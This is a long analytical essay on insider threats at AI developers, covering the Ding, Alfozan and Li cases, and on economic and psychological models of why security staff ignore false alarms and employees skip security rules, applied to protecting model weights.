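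Nobody could check every transfer at this scale, but that is a weaker excuse for missing the pattern. On one day in May 2022, Ding converted 129 files and then uploaded them to one personal account. Software that counted each employee's uploads, without inspecting their contents, might have flagged him that day. Its usefulness would have depended on how many other Google engineers move a hundred files to a personal account in a day, perhaps for innocent reasons. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on the insider threat had been "horrific".

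The voice changer is a clearer example of a missing control. Software allowlisting, one of the ten controls on Anthropic's list, would have required Ding to ask permission to install it, and he would have had trouble explaining why he needed it.

### An investigation that ended too early

Google caught one of Ding's uploads. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he sent 66 files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google automatically limited network access for staff travelling there, but evidently not enough to stop him. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the security team suspected he was about to change jobs and recruit his colleagues.

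On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, called Ding by video at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. where Ding was. Fuller testified that the room was very dark, that Ding looked slightly dishevelled, and that he did not seem to be in the office. Ding said that he had no other job and was not looking for one. He then signed a "self-deletion affidavit" stating that he had searched his devices and accounts for Google's information and permanently deleted all of it, and Fuller closed the case.

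Fuller had a real alert and followed it up, as OpenAI's responders did in June 2026. He also had a fairly harmless explanation, since engineers often change jobs, and it fitted the files he knew about. The 1,255 earlier documents were in the logs, but Google did not discover them until it searched Ding's network history three weeks later. In the meantime, it relied on Ding's word that he had complied. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. He therefore did so after signing the affidavit.

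A search of his uploads over the previous two years would have exposed him immediately. Such a search takes time and intrudes on an employee who may have done nothing serious. A company could adopt a rule that any confirmed upload of confidential files leads to a search of that person's past uploads. Investigators would then not have to decide during a conversation whether they believe the employee.

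### The badge

Google's cameras recorded another employee scanning Ding's badge for him on 4, 6 and 8 December. She told Google that Ding had asked her to do it so that he would appear to be working from the office. The employee was Ding's intern, and she testified at trial that he had not told her he was going to China to raise money for a startup. She also said it was not uncommon for employees to swipe badges for one another after Google introduced a return-to-office policy in 2023.

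This is one witness's impression, and she had reason to make the favour sound ordinary, but it is the most direct evidence in the case about how other staff treated a security rule. Ding committed theft. The intern's part was closer to a workaround, with no sign that she meant any harm. If she was right about her colleagues, many of them had come to see the badge as a way to prove attendance. The attendance policy gave them a motive to falsify a record that the security team also used.

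The false swipes should have helped to catch Ding. According to the indictment, Google compared badge scans with the network addresses from which employees logged in. If the two came from different places, the system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team. Ding's laptop was in China while his badge was in California, but The Wire China reported that Google failed to flag the mismatch.

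It is unclear why the signal failed. The system may not have generated it, or someone may have received it and considered it unimportant. Widespread badge-sharing would make the second explanation more likely, because each swipe for an absent colleague could have set off another harmless mismatch. Prosecutors cited the signal as one of Google's reasonable measures to protect its secrets, even though it had not worked in this case.

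### The tip and the verdict

Google found out from someone outside the company. On 24 November 2023, Ding presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own firm and boasted in his slides of his work on Google's computing platform. Google's security team learned of this late on 28 December and suspended his intranet access within an hour.

At 7.30 on the morning after his suspension, Ding entered the campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Half an hour later he deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop, which Google did not lock for another half hour. Google had taken 19 months to learn of the copying, then less than a day to shut him out. Detection was also much slower than response in the case of the contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models.

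The two sides disputed how closely Google had guarded the documents. Prosecutors said that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. The defence said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Each side had a reason to exaggerate, because information is legally a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. Grant Fondo, one of Ding's lawyers, also attacked Google's confidentiality labels, telling the jury that "no one seemed to know what the system was", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

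The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In a later motion, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), the defence said the jury had found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets not proved. These findings could reflect doubts about how Google protected the material, or about whether it was valuable or secret.

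In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). Prosecutors had offered no evidence that Ding passed the documents to anyone. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing.

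None of the documents contained model weights, and Ding's method would not have worked on weights because nobody can paste several terabytes of numbers into a notes application. A bandwidth cap or a block on outside storage would also hinder the transfer of a file that large, whereas 14,000 pages of text and screenshots pass easily. The human failures are more relevant to weight theft, since a thief of weights would also benefit from an investigator who accepts a signed promise or a colleague who makes a false location believable.

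### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He faces one charge of using or attempting to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He has not been convicted. The account below comes largely from prosecutors and OpenAI.

Prosecutors say Alfozan hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 28 September 2026. The details come from a BBC report that the Greek site Dnews carried as *Υπάλληλος της ΑΙ κατηγορείται ότι «φύτεψε» συσκευή καταγραφής σε αίθουσα συνεδριάσεων*. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into one of the television's USB ports. OpenAI staff found it two days later, and the company used its own AI models to identify the device and the employee who had placed it. Prosecutors say Alfozan came back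 to check on the device on 5 October. The same day, he left a bag unattended elsewhere in the building. OpenAI's security team opened the bag and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

The complaint alleges that Alfozan entered a room he had no authority to enter, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*. If so, either the door did not keep him out or somebody let him in. Many offices rely on people to stay out of rooms where they have no business, and staff may feel awkward about challenging a colleague who enters one.

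Some of the digital records predate the device. Prosecutors say that for about a month, until 16 September, Alfozan asked an AI productivity tool about OpenAI's buildings, its meeting rooms and where its executives were. NDTV reported from a court filing that he used an internal tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials would probably attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Investigators also linked prompts about building a recorder to a chatbot account associated with his spouse.

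OpenAI identified Alfozan only after it had the device. Before then, most of the queries to OpenAI's tools would have been hard to tell apart from routine office questions, such as where a meeting room is or who will be at a meeting. The questions about Saudi ministers were more unusual for someone who, according to the San Francisco Chronicle, worked on the product team. But a monitor that flagged every employee who asked about something outside their job would mostly have flagged people who were just curious.

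The internal tool also means that access rules have to protect information that used to be hard to find. An employee once had to know where to look for an executive's travel plans, and might have had to ask an assistant, who would wonder why. A tool that answers questions using documents from across the company removes that obstacle. If the tool's permissions let Alfozan see those documents, he broke no access rule by asking for them.

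One of Alfozan's lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the government had charged him only under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Mint carried in October. Prosecutors have described his contacts with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI venture. But they did not settle on a motive, writing that he might have wanted "to enrich himself", to help a foreign government, or both, according to AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

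Some of the other evidence also has competing explanations. Prosecutors emphasized the electronic devices in Alfozan's home and his family's one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers said that the devices monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box, that his wife's immigration status required her to leave the country, and that he was about to start parental leave, as Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

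A judge first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, then on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond over prosecutors' objections. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes the motion that led to this decision, in which his lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not complete.

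OpenAI has found no sign that Alfozan gained improper access to its weights, its code or its customers' data, The Free Press Journal reported. A recorder in a conference room could still help someone who wanted the weights later, for instance by revealing who has access to them or capturing something embarrassing about an executive. There is no evidence that Alfozan had such a plan.

### Claims at xAI and spying at Twitter

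xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer. The suit alleges that he downloaded proprietary material about Grok before moving to a competitor. According to reports cited in a commentary, SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*, he also allegedly deleted logs to cover his tracks. These are claims by one party to a civil suit. "Proprietary material" could mean anything from notes to source code, so the case is no evidence that anyone took weights.

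The alleged deletion points to a practical difference between the cases. When Ding wiped the PDF files from his laptop, Google's logs recorded him doing it, presumably because they were stored somewhere he could not reach. If employees can erase the record of what they did, compliance depends on their honesty, however strict the rule. A developer can prevent this without asking anything of its staff by sending each log entry straight to a system that the employee it describes has no permission to change.

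An older case at Twitter is the only one in this section in which a jury's finding that an insider worked for a foreign state still stands. In 2019 US prosecutors alleged that Saudi Arabia had recruited two Twitter employees to spy on thousands of accounts, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent, *Arrest of Saudi for lying to FBI shows kingdom’s reach in US*. In 2022 a jury convicted one former employee, Ahmad Abouammo, of spying for the kingdom, and he received a 42-month sentence. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to the kingdom's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

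If a state will pay that much for the details of some social media accounts, it could offer an engineer many times more for a frontier model and still spend a small fraction of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. A company can reduce this temptation by paying its staff well, but it cannot expect to outbid a government.

### What the cases can be used for

The table compares the three cases at AI developers. The entries for Li and Alfozan are allegations.

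| | Ding, Google | Alfozan, OpenAI | Li, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Trade secret convictions stand; appeal under way | Charged, not convicted | Civil suit |
| What he took or sought | Documents on AI chips and data centres | Recordings of executives' meetings | Proprietary material on Grok |
| Rule at issue | Keep confidential documents inside Google | Stay out of the executive room; no secret recording | Take no company material to a new employer |
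| What the records held | 1,255 uploads, a shared video, a location mismatch | Queries about rooms and executives; camera footage | Downloads, some logs of which he allegedly deleted |
| Who else bent a rule | An intern who scanned his badge | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| What delayed action | Pasted text looked harmless; an investigator closed the case on a signed promise | Queries resembled ordinary questions | Possibly the deleted logs |

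All of these men were noticed, and two of them seem to have made it easy. Ding advertised his Google experience on stage, and Alfozan, if prosecutors are right, left a second recorder in a bag with his own identification. More careful insiders are less likely to end up in court, so these cases probably make insiders look clumsier than they are. The cases also don't show how common such insiders are. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses security threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He may be right, but one arrest is not enough to support any particular number.

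Courts also see very little everyday rule-breaking. Nobody prosecutes an employee for swiping a friend's badge, and Google's badge-sharing came up only because one of the absent colleagues turned out to be a thief. For a study of compliance, the evidence of badge-sharing is more useful than the theft because it shows how ordinary staff behaved when they thought a rule did not matter much.

None of the cases is a proven theft of frontier model weights. This could be because the controls on weights work better than those on documents, which many more people need to open. It could equally be because fewer people have tried to steal weights, or because a theft went undetected. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a lack of known thefts is weaker evidence that the controls work than it would be for objects that guards can count.

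### Training against espionage

Some AI developers have not prepared their staff for spies. In March 2024, after Ding's first indictment, John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, said that some of the smaller companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all", according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). He recommended that they start by listing their proprietary data and who could access it.

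OpenAI's training is now much more vivid, people familiar with it told the Wall Street Journal. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about their work. The training also covers warnings about people who offer money, eavesdrop in cafés or try to seduce an employee. In one story, a US diplomat in Russia turned away a blonde woman who brought champagne to his hotel room. The spies then sent a red-haired woman, and then a young man.

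OpenAI also tells its staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on their devices on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards clean in case someone has recruited the kitchen or cleaning staff as spies. It repeats these precautions often, including on Slack. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about espionage.

The description of this training includes no figures on whether anyone behaves differently afterwards. Compliance with the small rules would be easy to check, since a security guard can count unwiped whiteboards at night. The effect of the scenarios is harder to test, because an employee may remember the playground story for years and still not recognise a friendly recruiter who works for a plausible startup and never asks for a secret outright.

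Ding's case also suggests a different kind of scenario, in which a colleague asks for a favour. Google had trained Ding, and he knew the documents were confidential, so another reminder would probably have changed little. Training might have helped his intern more, but warnings about strangers would not have prepared her for a request about a badge from an engineer she worked with. By her account, colleagues did one another such favours.

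## Models of why staff ignore alerts and skip rules

Ding's intern had little to gain by refusing to scan his badge for him, and if her colleagues did one another the same favour, she had little reason to expect trouble. Economists and security researchers have built several models of choices like hers. In most of them, the employee weighs the effort of following a rule against the likely consequences of ignoring it. For an alert, those consequences depend on how likely it is to be real.

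### The odds behind an alert

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out these odds for software that looks for intruders on a computer network. His argument rests on Bayes' theorem, the source of the earlier formula for the chance that an alert is real. With the same symbols (*b* for the base rate, *h* for the share of thefts flagged, and *f* for the share of harmless events flagged, or false alarm rate), dividing real alerts by false ones gives the odds that an alert is real:

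*b*/(1 − *b*) × *h*/*f*

The first fraction is the odds that an event is a theft before the system examines it, and the second is how much an alert multiplies those odds.

Axelsson imagined a small office network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if an intrusion detection system caught every intrusion, it needed a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the network's one security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms would be real.

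An alert is much less likely to be real when it concerns model weights, because theft is so much rarer. In an invented example, 500 people and automated jobs each access a developer's weights 200 times a day, 260 days a year. One of those 26 million logged accesses is a theft. The monitoring system flags 90% of thefts and 0.1% of harmless accesses, so it raises about 26,000 false alerts a year, or 100 per working day, and on average 0.9 real ones. About 1 alert in 29,000 is real.

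The table shows how much various changes would help.

| Change to the example | False alerts a year | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26,000 | 1 in 29,000 |
| The system flags every theft | 26,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
| False alarm rate of 0.01% | 2,600 | 1 in 2,900 |
| One judgement per user per day, with the same error rates | 130 | 1 in 145 |
| Two detectors must agree, and their errors are independent | 26 | 1 in 33 |
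| False alarm rate of about 3 in 10 million | 8 | 1 in 10 |

Judging a whole day's activity at once helps a great deal, provided the system can keep its false alarm rate at 0.1% per day. A system that flagged every day containing a suspicious access would flag about 18% of harmless days. Axelsson acknowledged that his results depended on how much activity was judged at once, which he had set at ten log records. Requiring two detectors to agree also helps less in practice than in theory, since an unusual but legitimate job may look suspicious to both. If Anthropic's second-stage filter performed as well here as in the company's tests, it would reduce the 26,000 false alerts to about 140, though it might also discard the alert for the actual theft.

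A false alarm rate of 0.1% was good by the standards of a few years ago. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors flagged about 1 in 100 harmless events, and only rare exceptions flagged as few as 1 in 1,000. A rate of 3 in 10 million is about 3,000 times lower than 0.1%.

Even specialists can underestimate how many false alerts a detector will produce. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes software trained to spot malicious commands. It produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they later attributed to the base rate. The paper still advises against making the software much less sensitive, on the grounds that missing an attack is worse than having analysts sift through false alerts.

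That advice works only if the analysts keep sifting through the alarms. Axelsson thought that a security officer whose alarms were mostly false would soon learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to check. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. The next section covers measurements of how people respond to alarms. He also repeated old security lore that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during a site's normal hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

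The "fallacy" in Axelsson's title is the belief that most alarms must be real because the system is accurate. An analyst who has stopped believing the alerts is not making this mistake, but it is harder to say whether investigating them still makes sense.

### What an alert is worth, and to whom

Investigating an alert is usually worth the cost to the company. Suppose that an investigation takes two hours and costs $200, that losing the weights would cost the company $1 billion, and that investigating a real alert always stops the theft in time. In the example with 26 million accesses, about 1 in 29,000 alerts is real, so investigating an alert is worth an average of $1 billion divided by 29,000, or about $35,000. Investigating all of them would cost $5.2 million a year and prevent an expected loss of $900 million. An alert is worth investigating if it has at least a 1 in 5 million chance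 of being real.

The least certain assumption is that a theft happens every year, but the result holds even if thefts are much rarer. If one happened only once a century, the average alert would still be worth about $350. The company should stop investigating only if it expects fewer than one theft in about 170 years.

Investigators may not always recognise a theft. If a theft happens once in ten years and tired analysts recognise only one in twenty thefts, investigating an alert is worth about $170 on average, which is less than it costs. Careless investigation can therefore make it rational for the company to stop investigating, although it would do better to cut the false alerts and have analysts investigate the rest properly.

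*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring signals, which makes the system useless. For model weights, waiting is safe only if the data leaves slowly, so a company that wants its analysts to wait for more evidence also needs a strict bandwidth cap.

The analyst has far less at stake than the company. At two hours each, 26,000 alerts a year would occupy 26 full-time analysts, each of whom would handle about 1,000 alerts a year and see a real one about once in 29 years. Suppose that an analyst who missed the theft would certainly lose a job worth $200,000. Skipping one alert would then save the analyst two hours of tedious work at an expected cost of about $7, while investigating it would be worth about $35,000 to the company.

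Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one person acts on behalf of another but doesn't share all the gains and losses. *Comply or die is dead* applies the idea to employees and security policy, and argues that companies can no longer rely on prohibitions and punishments. Liu, Wang and Camp, in *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, propose a "risk budget" that gives well-meaning insiders an incentive to take only as much risk as the organisation wants.

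The developer would also bear only part of the harm if a thief used a stolen model to attack a hospital. The $1 billion in the example counts only the company's loss, so even a company that weighed its own interests perfectly might spend too little on alerts.

The calculation also assumes that an analyst either investigates an alert or ignores it, but an analyst can also glance at it for a minute and close it with a plausible note. A manager who counts closed alerts couldn't tell this from a careful investigation, and an analyst under pressure to clear a queue may gain more from the quick look.

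### The compliance budget and the case for rejecting advice

Everyday rules also take time. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't comply with security policies. The employees considered the advantages and disadvantages of complying, both for themselves and, as they saw it, for the organisation. Beautement and colleagues concluded that managers should treat employees' willingness to comply as a limited budget. They argue that people comply up to a point, beyond which their compliance declines.

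Sasse explained in a later set of slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, that the burden adds up across all of a person's security tasks, and that perceived effort matters more than the effort an observer could measure. She counted delays, mental effort, and the trouble of restarting interrupted work as part of this burden. Her examples include people who spend 30 minutes a day logging in and people who use a device that jiggles the mouse to keep the screen from locking.

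If compliance works like a budget, an irritating rule can make staff less likely to follow an unrelated one. A researcher whose privileged session expires every hour might log in eight times a day. At a minute per login, that takes about 35 hours a year, and the interruptions probably disrupt work more than the lost minutes do. According to the model, the researcher then has less patience left for reading a colleague's request for access to the weights. A developer could test this by giving half of its researchers longer sessions and comparing how many planted bad requests each half approves.

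Without tests like this, the model is hard to disprove. Nobody knows how large an employee's budget is, so a manager can explain almost any lapse afterwards by saying the employee had used it up. Interviews have a similar weakness, because people who have broken a rule may prefer to blame the rule.

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that ordinary computer users are often right to reject security advice. Following the advice takes everyone effort every day, while its benefit cannot exceed the harm to the few who would become victims. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per user a year, or about one second a day. Any advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

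Herley also noted that American banks absorbed nearly all the money their customers lost to online fraud, so customers who studied web addresses to avoid fake sites were mainly saving the bank's money. As far as he could determine, every certificate warning users saw (a browser's message that it cannot confirm a website's identity) was a false alarm. He blamed the security specialists who gave the advice, and wanted them to learn more about the time and effort it demanded of users.

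The same method gives a very different answer for model weights. Suppose 500 people have access, and a rule they must follow removes a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion theft. The rule saves an expected $10 million a year, or $20,000 per person. If an hour of each person's time costs $200, the rule is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 100 hours a year, or about 23 minutes per working day. The size of the possible loss can therefore justify demands on these employees that would be absurd for bank customers. But if the rule reduces the risk by only a hundredth as much, the limit falls to 14 seconds a day, so a rule that protects weights can still fail Herley's test.

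The rule may still leave the researcher worse off, because the company receives the $20,000 while the researcher gives up the 23 minutes, often without getting a later deadline in return. Herley's argument about who bears the burden therefore still applies even where his calculations do not. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a post on the information security blog Bentham's Gaze, gives the example of mandatory training for which employees must find the time themselves and then justify it to their managers. It recommends that the security team negotiate paid time for the training in advance.

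That post also questions how much people calculate. Busy employees who know little about security tend to use rules of thumb and settle for a choice that seems good enough. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested this with real money in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities*. They recruited 150 online workers to log in daily to a mock bank account holding up to $5. The participants learned the chance that a script would empty the account (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much protection a second login step offered, and then chose whether to use it.

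More than half of participants made the choice that paid best, given the value of their time. At medium risk, 58% did so in the first round and 69% in the second. Participants facing the lowest risk made the best-paying choice far less often than those facing the highest. People tended to stick with their first decision.

The findings of Redmiles and colleagues therefore partly support the idea that people weigh costs and risks. Theft of weights is rarer than any of the risks they tested, which suggests that staff will judge it poorly. The participants also knew the odds and were protecting their own money, while staff usually don't know the odds and are protecting their employer's property. Given the tendency to repeat a first choice, a new employee who learns in the first week to approve requests without reading them may keep doing so.

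### Deterrence

Deterrence theory adds punishment to the employee's calculation. In the simplest version, people break a rule if their gain exceeds the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 should therefore deter someone as much as a 10% chance of losing $10,000. This assumes that people know the odds and care only about the average outcome.

Harsher penalties would not stop the analyst in the earlier example from skipping alerts, because a skipped alert is discovered only if it flagged a real theft. To raise the expected penalty from $7 to $200, the company would have to impose a penalty of almost $6 million on an analyst who missed a theft.

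The company can instead raise the probability of catching a skipped alert by planting fake alerts that look real. If 1 alert in 50 is planted and the penalty for skipping a planted one is worth $10,000 to the analyst, the expected penalty for skipping any alert is about $200. The planted alerts add only 2% to the workload. They also give analysts something to find, which may matter as much as the penalty.

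Deterrence is less promising for the other failures. A careless employee does not know there is anything to be punished for. Someone who steals for a cause, or because a foreign government has threatened a relative, may accept the punishment. Severe penalties for workarounds can even do harm. If confessing means dismissal, a researcher who has copied weights to an unapproved server has a strong reason to hide the copy from the company, which needs to know about it.

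In *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed managers of electroplating and chemical plants about why their firms obeyed environmental rules. Steady inspection and enforcement mattered far more to them than their firm's own past penalties or news of penalties elsewhere. Most chemical firms with a reputation to protect went well beyond what the law required, partly to manage risk. Firms and employees have different motives, but the finding about inspection fits the arithmetic above, in which frequent checks improve compliance more than a rare, harsh penalty. The employee surveys discussed later test the theory more directly.

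### When a second approver makes things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned the reasoning behind having a second person check requests in case the first misses a bad one. Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American nuclear sites were hurrying to add guards, he argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards can reduce security in three ways.

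The first is a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every safeguard at once. Adding engines to an aircraft reduces the chance that all of them stop but increases the chance that one catches fire and destroys the aircraft. Similarly, adding guards increases the chance that one of them is working for the enemy. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

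Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people take less care when they believe others will do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. For example, a developer might give more employees access to its weights because a second person now approves each request.

Shirking could make two-person control less effective than one careful approver. Suppose that each approver, working carefully, misses 20% of bad requests. If two approvers judge independently, both miss a bad request 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second automatically approves whatever the first has approved, the miss rate is 20%, the same as with one approver. If the first also relaxes, trusting the second to catch mistakes, and misses 40%, the pair's miss rate is 40%, twice that of one careful approver.

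These figures assume two approvers besides the requester. In the control Anthropic describes, the requester counts as one of the two people, so there is only one approver. If the requester is a thief, only that approver can stop the request, and an approver who clicks yes by reflex will miss every bad request.

Adding approvers to shorten the queue can also weaken the control, a form of Sagan's point that he did not discuss. Suppose 20 colleagues can each grant access alone, each refuses 80% of bad requests, and a refused employee can ask someone else. The chance that all 20 refuse a bad request is 0.8^20, or about 1%. The company can prevent this problem by assigning the approver at random and showing each approver any earlier refusals.

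Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) shows how much Sagan's conclusion depends on the numbers assumed. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one successful guard can stop an attack, two guards are 84% effective together, four are 76% effective, and six are useless. Bunn replaced the subtraction with a 15% proportional loss per added guard. Combined effectiveness then rises to about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a 5% loss, it rises to almost 100% and stays there.

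Two-person control involves only the start of these curves, where adding a second person helps even on Sagan's pessimistic numbers. If a lone approver catches 75% of bad requests, a pair will catch fewer only if both members drop below 50%. That would take a lot of shirking, but it could happen if people approve routine requests by reflex.

Bunn also pointed out that a small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and noted that Russia uses a three-person rule for guarding nuclear weapons. He saw no public data on how strong shirking and the other effects are, and suggested collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers test a site's guards. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a guard force that grew whenever security seemed inadequate. Common-mode errors reduced security, and shirking worsened those errors and made the force less efficient.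 Overcompensation alone did not reduce security. However, the simulation assumed a fixed capacity to supervise guards, so infiltration was bound to become easier as the force grew.

The assumption most worth checking is that approvers fail independently. John Downer begins a paper on redundancy with a British Airways 747 that lost power from all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 because all four had taken in the same volcanic ash. Two approvers can similarly fail together if they both rely on the explanation the requester typed into the form. A second approver who asks the requester's manager whether the work exists would provide a more independent check than two more people reading the same explanation.

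### Duty and professional identity

Hardly any analysts would spend two hours on an alert if they cared only about the $7. But OpenAI's on-call staff traced the suspicious activity of June 2026 to its source, and a Google investigator questioned Ding, who was in China, by video. Neither case shows why they investigated. Their managers may have been watching, and the warnings may have looked more credible than most. But many people who work in security presumably want to catch intruders and would be ashamed to miss one.

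Researchers can easily add this motive to the models by giving the analyst some satisfaction from doing the job well. But if they infer the strength of an employee's sense of duty only from whether the employee complied, the models can fit any result and so can't predict compliance. Researchers would need to measure sense of duty separately, for instance by asking new analysts how they see their role and later counting how many planted alerts each one catches.

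Bunn treated guards' belief that they are valued members of a team as crucial to their performance, and worried that cuts to pay and benefits would weaken it. He also cited interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. He argued that they would be more likely to stay and fight if there were enough of them to win. Unlike in shirking, more colleagues make each person's effort seem worthwhile here. Analysts who think their monitoring system could never catch a competent thief may give up for the same reason, however strong their sense of duty.

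Commitment to the job can also lead people to break rules. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, added a fourth problem to Sagan's three, which is that the most dedicated workers defeat security when it gets in the way of their work. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and post complicated passwords where they can reach them. They can see the benefit of finishing on time, whereas a security breach is a remote possibility. At an AI developer, pride in the job may lead a security analyst to open the thousandth alert, but it may also lead a researcher to copy the weights to a faster server to finish an experiment.

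## Experiments on people given unreliable alarms

Psychologists had studied how people respond to false alarms long before Axelsson predicted that security officers would learn to ignore them. Shlomo Breznitz published a book on the subject, *Cry Wolf*, in 1984, and specialists in disaster warnings still draw on it. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) cites the book and reports that people take fewer precautions over time against hazards with many false alarms. Later experimenters measured how much less people respond to alarms that are unreliable, mostly by testing students on tasks that have little to do with security.

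### Answering alarms about as often as they are true

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Each alarm combined a green, yellow or red light with an aircraft cockpit sound of low, medium or high urgency. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest took an all-or-none approach.

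Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose answering a true alarm and ignoring a false one each earn a point. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while someone who matches by answering a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If 25% of alarms are true, ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time, and matching is again right 62.5% of the time.

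The case against matching is much stronger for model weights, because a missed theft does far more harm than a wasted investigation. In the earlier example with 26 million accesses, where about 1 alert in 29,000 was real, an analyst who matched that rate would investigate one alert in 29 years. No employer would tolerate that, and the lowest rate Bliss and colleagues tested was 25%, so the experiment gives no reason to expect people to match rates this low. It does suggest that people base how often they respond on the share of true alarms, even when a different policy would serve them better.

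*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation that appears to describe the same students, reports that an alarm's urgency and the main task's difficulty changed response rates only modestly. A developer that marks its most serious alerts in red should therefore expect only a modest improvement.

Being able to check an alarm helps more. In later laboratory experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could look at the information behind them, even when checking took more effort. The size of the effect depended on how busy they were with other tasks. Security analysts can usually open the logs behind an alert, so there is reason to expect less cry-wolf behaviour from them than from Bliss's students, provided they have time to look.

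People don't always respond more to more reliable alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports recent experiments on spotting road hazards in which participants ignored warning sounds, even highly reliable ones. It also cites other driving simulator studies that found similar response rates despite different false alarm rates. Drivers can see the road for themselves, so even an accurate warning may add little for them, whereas an analyst would have no other way of noticing most transfers.

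### Trusting an alarm's silence

An alarm system also affects people when it is silent. The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished between two responses. Alarm response is the tendency to act on an alert, and what Meyer called *reliance* is the tendency to hold back as long as there is no alert. These definitions come from *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler. A guard who runs to every alarm but also patrols constantly in case the alarm has missed something has high alarm response and low reliance.

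In theory, the two should depend on different things. Alarm response should depend on the chance that an alarm is true, and reliance on the chance that silence is right. In the earlier symbols for the base rate (*b*), the share of threats flagged (*h*) and the false alarm rate (*f*), the chance that an unflagged event is harmless is

(1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*b*).

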